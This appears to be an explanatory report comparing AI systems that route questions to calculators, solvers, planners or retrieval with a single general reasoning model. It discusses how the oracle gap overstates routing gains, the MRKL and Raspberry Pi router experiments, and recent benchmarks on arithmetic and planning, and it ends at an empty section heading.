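# Routing problems to solvers, code, tables and retrieval, compared with a single general reasoner

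## What routing a problem means and how its gain is measured

Routing, in a system built around a language model, means choosing how the system will answer each question. A language model learns from a very large body of text to produce text of its own, and one model can draft a letter, explain a poem or attempt a sum. Some systems leave everything to the model, while others first identify the type of problem and hand part of the work to older, narrower software, such as a calculator, a database, a search engine or a program for logic puzzles. The usual way of scoring the possible gain from routing overstates it, which makes it harder to tell which arrangement gives more right answers.

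A chatbot could receive these three questions within a minute: What is 48,391 times 7,206? How many Moroccan dirhams does a US dollar buy today? Should a city charge drivers to enter its centre? The multiplication has one answer, 348,705,546, and a fixed procedure reaches it every time. The model can't work out today's exchange rate by reasoning, because the rate was set after its training ended, so the system has to look it up. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early routing design from the company AI21 Labs, uses the dirham to make this point. No calculation or lookup would settle the question about the city, so a good reply weighs congestion against fairness in ordinary prose.

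These questions belong to different *regimes*, the kinds of computation that problems call for, such as exact arithmetic, logical deduction, querying a table or looking up a fact. A *route* is one way of answering, either with the general model alone or with the model plus one particular tool. The *router* chooses a route for each question before the system answers it. A *general reasoner* is a single language model that answers every question in text, without a router or outside tools. It can still write a *chain of thought*, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer, and work through the multiplication there digit by digit.

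A model uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a structured request that outside software executes and answers. In the weather example in OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, the model requests the temperature in Paris and the developer's program supplies it. The model then receives the whole exchange, including the result, and writes a sentence for the user. *Retrieval* means fetching passages from documents or the web and giving them to the model, which is how a system would handle the dirham. A *symbolic solver* works out answers from a formal statement by fixed rules, so someone or something must first translate the problem out of English, a step called *formalisation*. Regimes can be fine-grained. For example, the router in *SymbolLKG* (2026), a system for logic problems, picks the solver Z3 for arithmetic and constraint puzzles and the theorem prover Prover9 for strict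 first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some").

Much of the literature uses "routing" to mean choosing between models, whereas this report is about choosing between ways of answering. *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, points out that most existing routers look for the most cost-effective model. They typically give easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Given a multiplication problem, the larger model still answers by producing text, whereas a calculator does the multiplication. *Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the choice of method by holding the model fixed and changing only the way it answers. The gain is calculated the same way for both choices, and researchers who compare models have done much of the careful work on measuring it.

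### Algorithm selection, the older form of the problem

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. Rice named it in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a Purdue University report that appeared as an article the following year. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) gives the modern statement, which starts with a set of problem instances, a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. The task is to build a selector that maps each instance to an algorithm so that overall performance is as good as possible. In practice, a selector uses features of the instance that are quick to compute, because a feature that takes as long to compute as the answer is useless.

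For decades, most people measured every algorithm on a collection of problems and used only the one with the best average. *A Portfolio Approach to Algorithm Selection* (Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues, 2003) called this "winner-take-all" and showed how much slower it can be than choosing an algorithm for each problem. The paper compared three programs for deciding which bids to accept in a complicated auction. One of them, CPLEX, was far faster on average than the other two. A selector that predicted each program's running time and ran the one with the lowest prediction was still more than three times as fast as CPLEX, because the other two programs were quick on some of the problems where CPLEX was slow.

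The measures of routing gain come from this literature. The *best fixed route* is the single route that scores highest when used for every question. The *oracle* is an imaginary router that solves a question whenever any available route does. The *oracle gap* is the difference in accuracy between them, and it is meant to show the most that routing could gain. A real router's score is the share of this gap it closes. Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors for combinatorial problems closed between 25 and 96 percent of the gap.

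Language models fit the scheme imperfectly. The auction programs all took the same formal input, while a question in English has to become an expression, a query or a formal statement before a tool can use it. So a system can pick the right tool and still give it the wrong input. In the arithmetic tests of Karpas and colleagues, a calculator did the sums, and every error came from giving it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation. Scoring is also coarser, because answers are mostly just right or wrong, whereas running times rarely tie. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 models on four benchmarks. In three of the four, more than half the models tied for the best score on a typical question, which leaves a router little to choose between.

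### A worked example

Suppose 100 questions arrive, with the following invented but plausible success rates.

| Kind of question | Number | General model | With the right tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 40 | 80% (32 right) | 95% (38 right) |
| Factual | 30 | 60% (18 right) | 85% (25.5 right) |
| Open | 30 | 70% (21 right) | no tool; 70% (21 right) |
| All | 100 | 71 right | 84.5 right |

The general model alone gets 71 questions right, and perfect routing gets 84.5, a gain of 13.5. Real routers make mistakes. If the router chooses correctly 90 percent of the time for every kind of question, and a misrouted question, such as the one about the city sent to a calculator, is answered correctly only 20 percent of the time, the expected score is 0.9 × 84.5 + 0.1 × 20, or about 78. Misrouting one question in ten therefore removes nearly half the gain.

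The break-even point follows from the same sum. If *P* is the score with perfect routing, *M* the score on misrouted questions and *G* the score of the general model, a router raises the overall score only when its accuracy exceeds (*G* − *M*) / (*P* − *M*). Here that is 51 / 64.5, or about 79 percent, so a router that picks correctly three times out of four would leave this system worse off than having no router.

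The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that misrouted questions are answered with 20 percent accuracy, which is harsh, since many of them would stay with the general model. If the router's only mistake is to leave one in ten of the arithmetic and factual questions with the general model, the score is about 83 and routing can hardly do worse than the general model alone. The second is the strength of the general model. If its accuracy rises to 95 percent on arithmetic and 75 percent on facts, with the tools unchanged, it scores 81.5 unaided. With misrouted questions back at 20 percent, the router accuracy needed to break even then rises to about 95 percent, because routing has much less to gain.

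### Why the oracle flatters routing

Perfect routing in that example means knowing the kind of every question. The oracle gives a higher score because it picks each route after the answers are known.

Suppose two routes each have a 60 percent chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent. Both fail on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of questions, so the oracle scores 84 percent. A router must choose before either route has answered, so its expected score is 60 percent however good it is. The oracle scores 24 points higher because it selects from both answers using the answer key.

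The same results can arise without randomness, if one route always solves the same 60 questions out of 100, the other always solves its own 60, and the two sets share 36. A single run of each route then gives the same counts as before, apart from chance variation: both right on 36 questions, exactly one right on 48, and neither on 16. In this case, though, a router that learned to recognise the questions could reach 84. Many benchmarks record only one run per route, which isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

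If the general model and the fitting tool made independent errors on the 100 questions above, perfect routing between them would score 88.8, more than four points above its actual score. The router that scored 78 closes about half of the actual gap but only 40 percent of the gap implied by assuming independence.

Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, studied this bias in programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, many of which make random choices as they search. In their simplest example, every program is an identical copy of one randomised program. Choosing among the copies cannot help, yet the oracle's score improves with every copy added. With 21 real randomised programs, 50 problems and 50 runs of each program on each problem, they found that luck made up about 15 percent of the apparent gap between the best single program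 and the oracle. Deterministic programs added almost nothing to the bias. Exact tools such as calculators should therefore add little, but the model that writes the tool call can still add some because its output varies between runs.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, extended the argument to language models, which normally pick their words partly at random. If the routes have chances *p*₁, *p*₂, … of solving a given question, a router that commits to one route has an expected score of at most the largest of these. If the routes fail independently, the oracle's expected score is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…. With ten independent routes at 10 percent each, the oracle scores 65 percent, while the router's ceiling is 10 percent. Without independence, two routes at 50 percent can give an oracle score anywhere from 50 to 100 percent, depending on how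 often they fail together.

On real data the excess is smaller than the toy cases suggest. Chen used 30 answers per question from each of 11 small open models, and the excess was 0.4 percentage points on school word problems, 3.5 on competition mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. That is still about the size of the gains from routing. For example, the learned router of Zhou and colleagues beat the best fixed route by 2.8 points.

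Averaging several runs before picking the best route reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually a bit too high. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimate that when the routes are in truth equally good, the excess is roughly σ√(2 ln *L* / *G*), where *L* is the number of routes, *G* the number of runs of each and σ the spread between runs. The excess therefore grows with more routes and shrinks with more runs. With up to ten runs per model, they found accuracy overstated by as much as 8.7 percent. Most of the team works at Martian, a company that sells routing, so the correction goes against its own interest. After the correction, choosing the best of 21 models for each question would still have averaged 88.8 percent across 16 benchmarks, against 82.4 for the best single model on each.

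A simple control is to run one route several times. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) did this with three models on 500 competition problems. The best model, Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano, scored 96.1 percent. Choosing the best model for each problem in advance would have scored 97.4 percent, and the any-model oracle scored about 98. Running Nemotron Nano three times and keeping any correct answer did about as well as running all three models once. An oracle built from one run per model scored between 97.4 and 98.6 percent, depending only on which run it used.

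This matters for the 17-point oracle gap that Zhou and colleagues report between ways of answering. They ran each way once per task, and they take the gap as real because different ways succeed on different tasks. Luck alone would also produce that pattern. In the 60 percent example with random errors, both routes solve only 36 of the 84 questions that at least one of them solves. Single runs can't show how much of the gap is real, though some of it surely is, since a loop of reasoning and tool use, including web search, raised GPT-5 from 28 to 72 percent on one benchmark.

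Even when measured correctly, the gap between the best single model and the oracle is only an upper limit on what a router can gain. On two benchmarks with gaps of about 19 and 20 points, Lu and colleagues found that the same simple router did worse than the best single model on one and closed 8 percent of the gap on the other. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods and finds that they perform similarly, well short of the oracle. It argues that this is because a router has to predict success from the question alone, while some of the difficulty only shows up once a model has tried.

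### Three positions

People disagree about what should choose the route, if anything. Advocates of a separate router want it to identify each question's regime, send the question to an exact tool, and leave questions that no tool fits to the general model. Advocates of one general reasoner argue that a strong model writing out its chain of thought does well enough in every regime that a router's mistakes would outweigh the gains from the tools. Advocates of *self-routing* want the answering model to choose the route or decide, as it works, when to call a tool.

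A separate router and a self-routing model can perform very differently even with the same tools. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) tests both arrangements with the same small language model and the same solvers. The separate router got 98.3 percent of the trials right, and the self-routing model got 58.7 percent. The test favored the router because three-quarters of the queries were structured, and small models are the most likely to misjudge when they need a tool.

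## The case for a separate router and exact tools

People who favour a separate router think that some failures are inherent to language models, and that a bigger model would only make them rarer. Karpas and colleagues made this argument in May 2022, when AI21 Labs already had its own large language model, Jurassic-1. They called such models essential, but wanted to stop using one network for work that a database or calculator already did without mistakes.

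They listed four failures:

1. Stale facts. Their examples include the dirham's exchange rate, share prices and the weather.
2. No access to private data. A company's client list or the state of an online game never appeared in the training text.
3. Unreliable calculation. Jurassic-1 and GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, added two-digit numbers well and produced confident nonsense for four-digit ones. Karpas and colleagues expected larger models to improve, but never to match the robustness of "an HP calculator from the 1970s".
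4. The cost of retraining one model for everything. Extra training on one task made a model better at that task and less versatile, so a company had to run many large models or train one on a hundred tasks at once. Adding a task later meant training on all of them again, because a network that trains only on the new task tends to lose the old ones. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*.

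Even if a model can learn to add, a calculator is worth calling as long as it costs less or makes fewer mistakes. AI21's co-founder Yoav Shoham made a stronger claim in *Language models that reason*, arguing that people learn the principles of addition and that reasoning with symbols does not emerge from the statistics in a network's weights. The case for a router doesn't depend on that claim.

The MRKL design uses a small specialised network as a router, which sends each question to one of a set of expert modules. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary software such as a currency converter or a database connection. A module's output can be the final answer or the input to another module, which lets the system answer a question in several steps. The router sends a question that fits no module to the general model.

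Karpas and colleagues claimed several benefits for this arrangement besides access to current facts and private data. The general model is a safe fallback. Engineers can add a module without disturbing the others, and only the router needs retraining. Users can also see the calculation behind an answer.

The fallback handles only questions that the router recognises as fitting no module, so it doesn't help when the router wrongly sends a question to the calculator. Each added module also gives the router another wrong place to send a question. Karpas and colleagues left the router's choices for "a separate discussion", and their experiment tested the step after the choice.

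### The calculator experiment

Before the calculator can run, the model has to extract the numbers and the operation, such as 58, 12 and addition from "How much is 58 plus 12?" Karpas and colleagues trained Jurassic-X, their MRKL system, to do this. They fixed the 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) of a version of Jurassic-1 and trained only ten extra tokens, which they added to each question. A *token* is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes.

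In one test, they trained the system on 40 sums of one-digit numbers. It then added numbers of every length up to nine digits without an error, on 50 problems for each length above one digit. Multiplication gave the same result except for one error at six digits. In an earlier test, GPT-3 added without a calculator and got 100 percent of two-digit sums right, 80 percent at three digits, 26 percent at four and 9 percent at five.

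These results are old now, and the comparison was uneven even then. GPT-3 had to calculate, whereas Jurassic-X only had to copy out the digits, which gets little harder as the numbers grow. The model also scored 100 percent at every length with no training, given ten examples in its prompt.

Changing the wording lowered accuracy much more. After training on digits, the system got only 15.6 percent of problems right when the numbers were written as words, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen". After training on words, it got 98.7 percent right on digits. With ten examples instead of training, accuracy on sums written in words fell from 100 percent for two-digit numbers to 60 percent for five-digit numbers and zero for nine-digit numbers. Another version, trained only on problems with one operation, got 1 percent right on questions such as "what is the sum of 2 and the product of 4 and 8".

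Karpas and colleagues concluded that each module needs its own training data and strict testing, but that this effort is usually manageable. That seems right for a calculator, where a few templates cover many problems. It is less obvious for a tool with more complex input, such as a logic solver.

Newer models show the same split between calculating and extracting. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) tests three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with Lean, a formal language that a computer can execute. Using Lean reduced the accuracy lost to longer numbers, but it reduced the accuracy lost to additional operations only in the 1.7- and 8-billion-parameter versions. This is probably because software can evaluate any expression it is given, but the model must still work out which quantities to combine.

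### A router that learns from examples

Avyay Sadhu, Alvaro Velasquez and Lekai Chen tested whether to route questions to exact tools or have one general model answer them all, and they report the results in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*. They used a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. It suits a router well because, without a graphics chip, it can run only a small model. Theirs was Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They argue that many questions that look like reasoning can be answered by a fixed procedure, so having a model approximate the answer wastes time and energy and adds errors. The model took about six seconds to answer an arithmetic question, while an exact evaluator took one millisecond.

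The router sorts questions into four categories. Arithmetic goes to the evaluator, and algebra goes to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Logic goes to an engine that applies rules to the known facts until no new facts appear. From "Felix is a cat" and "All cats are animals", for example, it derives that Felix is an animal. Word problems go to the language model, which also takes over when a solver can't parse its input.

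To choose a category, the software first replaces every word or symbol with a label for one of twelve *token classes*, such as command word, number, operator, name or rule keyword ("if", "all"). It collapses a run of narrative words into one label and keeps at most 15 labels. "Calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number, and so does "calculate 91 × 7".

The router then needs a rule for which strings count as arithmetic. The rule is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads one symbol at a time, moves to a new state or stays in the same one, and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. Sadhu and colleagues built these automata with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

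L* puts two kinds of query to a "teacher", which is any source of answers about the category. A *membership query* asks whether a particular string belongs. An *equivalence query* proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher must either confirm it or supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

For arithmetic, L* first submits "command" alone, and the teacher answers no. It also answers no to "command, number", as in "calculate 4". After more queries, L* submits "command, number, operator, number", as in "calculate 4 + 3", and the teacher answers yes. L* records the answers in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each ending, and two beginnings share a state if their rows match. "Calculate" and "calculate 4" both get a no, but adding "+ 3" completes a sum only for "calculate 4", so they need separate states. Once every next symbol leads from each state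 to exactly one state already in the table, L* builds an automaton and submits it as an equivalence query. For arithmetic, the teacher found no counterexample, so learning stopped.

The teacher was rather makeshift. Phi-4-mini answered membership queries with a yes or no, but many strings that L* submits match no real sentence, and a check on the string's features answered those. For equivalence queries, Sadhu and colleagues tested the automaton on 40 labelled questions, so "no counterexample" meant only that the automaton got those 40 right. The finished router runs one automaton per category, in a fixed priority order, and treats anything none of them accepts as a word problem. Each decision takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

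### What the Raspberry Pi results compare

On 100 new questions, 25 per category, the router chose the right category every time. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers. The tool-calling agent is the self-routing model, which has the same solvers. In Program-of-Thought, the model writes a short Python program for each question and the computer runs it. The token limit is the most the model could write, and it matters for the routers only on word problems.

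| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned router, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Learned router, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Hand-written router, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99.0 |
| Hand-written router, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19 | 79.7 |
| Program-of-Thought | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Tool-calling agent | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |
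| Model alone, 30 tokens | 48 | 40 | 53 | 8 | 37.3 |

Comparing 78.0 with 58.7, as Sadhu and colleagues do to isolate the routing, is fairer than comparing 98.3 with 58.7. Raising the limit from 30 tokens to 512 lifted the score from 78.0 to 98.3, and the whole gain came from word problems. The agent had no such room to work. It wrote a single tool call for each question, and the paper gives no token limit for it. Of the 19 points between 78.0 and 58.7, more than 17 come from arithmetic, algebra and logic. The agent often never called the logic engine, and it wrote malformed calls for algebra.

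Even the fairer pair mixes choosing a tool with translating the question into the tool's input. The agent had to write the equation or expression into its tool call, whereas the router passed the question on unchanged and the solver extracted the numbers with hand-written patterns. Some of the agent's losses were therefore translation errors, which the router avoided because the patterns fitted the test questions.

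Program-of-Thought is the stronger alternative. At 30 tokens, the router scores 6 points higher and runs nearly nine times as fast. At 512 tokens, its lead grows to 26 points, but 21 of those come from logic, where Phi-4-mini had trouble turning the rules into correct Python. The speed advantage is specific to the 30-token setting, and at 512 tokens the router uses about 50% more energy than Program-of-Thought.

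The study also did not properly test the general reasoner. Phi-4-mini alone scored 37.3 percent, but it had at most 30 tokens, too few for a useful chain of thought, and 17 percent of its attempts failed because the software could not find an answer in the output. Sadhu and colleagues never ran it alone with 512 tokens on arithmetic, algebra and logic. The longer limit helped on word problems, so it might have closed a good part of the gap here too.

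### Hand-written rules did just as well

The perfect routing score is less impressive than it looks because each question's label was its source. All the logic questions came from the RuleTaker dataset, all the word problems from GSM8K, and the arithmetic and algebra questions from separate modules of DeepMind Mathematics. A router could score 100 percent by recognising each source's writing style, without recognising arithmetic or logic more generally.

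Rules that Sadhu and colleagues wrote by hand early in the project also reached 100 percent, as did a simple classifier using features of the text. As the table shows, the system with hand-written rules scored slightly higher than the learned one. The difference came entirely from the word problems, which both versions sent to the same model, so routing can't explain it.

Sadhu and colleagues credit Phi-4-mini's answers to membership queries for part of L*'s success. Their evidence is a comparison with RPNI, which builds an automaton from labelled examples without a teacher. RPNI got 86 percent, mostly because it misrouted nine of the 25 word problems. But L* also reached 100 percent when the feature check replaced Phi-4-mini as the teacher, so we can't use the gap to judge the value of a language model in that role.

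Their better argument is that hand-written rules are brittle, while a learned router can take on a new category from new examples. That may be true, but they didn't test it, and people wrote the twelve token classes by hand. They concede that the perfect score reflects how well separated the categories were. The sample is also small, and 25 correct out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of about 87 percent on similar questions.

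Ordinary users often blur these categories. "What do I owe if three of us split 84 dollars?" needs only one division but is phrased as a word problem, so this router would probably send it to the language model, which takes more than two minutes on the Pi at the 512-token limit. Recognising the type of problem from unfamiliar wording is much harder than the test the router passed.

### Which of the four failures remain in late 2026

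Every model that answers from memory is still prone to stale facts. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested models on facts that had changed since their training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna got 23.3 percent of open questions right without search and 93.5 percent with it. Search helped less on the harder questions in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), raising GPT-5.4's score from 48.6 to 70.1 percent. Hu and colleagues traced most of the remaining failures to the step after retrieval, when the model had the right evidence but conflicting pages misled it. Both studies support giving a model access to search, but neither supports a separate router, because the models themselves chose what to search for.

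Private data is the simplest case. A model can't read a company's client list unless somebody gives it access, however much public text it has been trained on. A database connection solves the problem with or without a router.

Calculation has changed the most. In February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues still found in *AI-rithmetic* that every model they tested without a tool, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, lost accuracy as the numbers grew, with errors already common at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it could run code, and erred only when it skipped the tool or miscopied the result.

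By the end of October the strongest models had almost stopped making arithmetic errors. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) set 220 sums and products, of which GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20, and made mistakes only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. An HP calculator from the 1970s showed about ten digits, so it could not have displayed the problems these models got wrong. On problems that fit, though, it would have given the same correct answer every time, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol sometimes gave wrong answers that looked just like its right ones.

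For small models, the 2022 argument for a calculator still holds almost unchanged. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five models of roughly 0.8 to 3 billion parameters nearly 17,000 multiplications, none harder than three digits by four. The models had to answer without writing out any working, and they got between 25 and 61 percent right. Models that fit on a Raspberry Pi are about this size.

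The argument about retraining is the hardest of the four to judge. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can go on learning, still calls catastrophic forgetting the central obstacle. In Mohsenvand's work, early arithmetic training cut a 0.8-billion-parameter model's score for following instructions by 16.4 points. The remedy was a switch that turns the arithmetic training off when the model doesn't need it, restoring the original model exactly. This resembles MRKL's use of separate modules.

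On the other side, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) reports that five of six open models trained further on newer text also improved on questions about the time before their original cutoff, although the Llama models among them gained little new knowledge. *TFGN* (2026) describes deployed frontier models as frozen, so that adding a new codebase or body of regulations means full retraining or fragile add-ons, but it also acknowledges that the leading labs keep updating their flagship models with about a trillion tokens at a time. Retraining is therefore possible for a company with that budget, but one that only wants to add a currency converter still has good reason to connect it as a tool.

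## The case for one general reasoner

The strongest models now rarely need a calculator, and people who favour one general reasoner expect that models will rarely need tools for other kinds of problems either. On this view, a router and its tools are worth having only while models are weak.

The best-known argument for expecting this comes from Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human expertise "by a large margin". He explained that computing power looks fixed over the few years of a research project, so the quickest way to improve results is to build in what people know about the problem. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and a method that can use more of it eventually overtakes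 one that relies on expert knowledge.

Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search. Go followed 20 years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In each case, Sutton argues, built-in knowledge helped at first, progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

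The router on the Raspberry Pi is a fair example of what Sutton distrusts, because its hand-made categories and patterns would not get better if it ran on a faster computer.

Sutton's argument is weaker against the tools themselves. A theorem prover is a search program, and search is one of the two methods that he expects to scale. Arithmetic is an even clearer exception. Nobody has replaced the adding circuits in a processor with a learned network, because people already know an exact procedure that takes almost no computation. Sutton also gives no date for the long run, and he accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". A company choosing a design for next year may reasonably care more about the short term.

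### Training on answers that a program can check

A *reasoning model* writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers make one by training a text-predicting language model further, using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, is a well-known example.

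One common method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program scores each one. The training procedure compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model has nothing to learn from, so the problems should be neither too easy nor too hard for it.

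The model doesn't have to be shown how to reason. Attempts in which it breaks the problem into steps or corrects a mistake tend to be right more often, so training makes those habits more common.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, applied this to planning for robots under safety rules, such as never placing anything on a fragile block. An existing planning program solved the practice problems, and a second program checked the solutions. Fan and colleagues trained a model on the solutions that passed, then ran GRPO with rewards from formal checks. The resulting model beat commercial models with far more parameters on this kind of planning. The exact software was used during training, and the finished model can run without it.

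One reason the router's advantage might shrink is that training on checkable answers needs a checker, and checkers exist mostly for problems that already have exact tools. General models should therefore improve fastest on the problems where a router helped most.

### Why writing out the steps adds computing power

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and it passes the text through each layer once to produce a token. A layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but it can advance a calculation only a little when each step depends on the result of the one before. As a simplification, a model with 60 layers can do about 60 such steps. If a problem needs 1,000 steps and has no shortcut, the model can't solve it in one pass.

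With a chain of thought, the model writes down an intermediate result, and the next forward pass starts from there. For a 60-layer model, a hundred tokens of working amount to 6,000 layers in sequence. The written text also serves as memory, because the model can look back at it.

Complexity theory makes the difference between answering at once and writing out intermediate steps exact for idealised versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer that answers in a single pass can compute only what fixed-depth circuits can, a class called TC⁰. If it can first write intermediate tokens, up to a number polynomial in the length of the question, it can do anything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the second class is much larger, although nobody has proved it. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training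 may fail to find them.

Some questions don't need serial work. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should LLMs Reason?*, tested seven models of 3 to 35 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning helped on some tasks, but on others it barely improved accuracy or reduced it, while using many more tokens. This fits the theory, since some tasks, such as recalling a capital city, have no intermediate steps to write down.

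The proposed remedy is a kind of router. It measures uncertainty over the model's first 64 tokens, then picks a direct answer, an ordinary one or a full chain of thought. This saved 16 to 55 percent of the tokens at similar accuracy. So even a system with one model and no tools can gain from routing, by choosing how much reasoning to use on each question.

### Planning without a planner

For years, planning was a standard example of something language models could not do. A planning problem gives a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and asks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For instance, a plan to deliver a package from Paris to London is to load it onto a truck, drive to London and unload it. PDDL is a formal language for describing these problems, and a *planner* is a symbolic solver that searches for the sequence.

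*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tests models on 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Its latest results include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks go up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas a benchmark often used in earlier studies has at most five blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a program called VAL checked every plan.

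Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA, the baseline planner in earlier studies. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning likely caused the jump from 20 to 205.

Some of the plans were very long, including one of GPT-5's with 1,729 steps. A model that got each step right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete a plan of that length only about 18 percent of the time.

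To test whether the models relied on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in the tasks with a random string, which makes no difference to a planner. The number of tasks solved fell only from 245 to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but from 205 to 152 for GPT-5 and to zero for GPT-4.1.

Gemini's chain of thought showed that it recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, despite the scrambling. One was Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. Practice on similar puzzles in training may therefore have helped. In the other four domains, Gemini solved only seven fewer tasks after the scrambling, which is hard to explain by memory of the puzzles.

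### The planners' reply

The totals hide a large difference between domains. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Better of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 25 |
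| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 31 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (fetching tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| All | 234 | 245 | 231 | 279 |

Gemini and the planner each win four domains. Gemini's biggest leads are in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions. Without Spanner, the planner would lead 204 to 200, so the overall winner depends on which domains the benchmark includes.

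A router that sent each domain to whichever of the two did better would have solved 279 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. With the names scrambled, it would have solved 268. These figures slightly overestimate how a router would do on new tasks, because its choices are based on the same results used to score it. In Transport, for example, the scores were 33 and 30, and that order could easily reverse on new tasks.

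But in planning, unlike most regimes, software can check a finished plan quickly. A system could run Scorpion Maidu first, call Gemini only on the 126 tasks that the planner leaves unsolved, and keep any plan that VAL accepts. It would solve at least 279 of these 360 tasks without having to predict which route would work. With a reliable checker, a real system can therefore match the oracle by running both routes where necessary.

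Running several systems and keeping any valid plan also works without a language model. Corrêa and colleagues ran DecStar, another competition winner, which beat Scorpion Maidu in two domains. Taking the best of the three planners in each domain gives 253 solved tasks, so running all three would have solved at least eight more than Gemini.

The planners also need far less computing power. They run on a single processor core and typically finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the tasks, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. The study counted any valid plan as a success, but planners keep a decisive lead when the task is to find the shortest one. In Blocksworld, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then rebuilt the stacks, which works but wastes moves.

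In one respect the comparison was kind to the planners, because the tasks arrived in PDDL and needed no formalisation.

### Olympiad mathematics from 2024 to 2026

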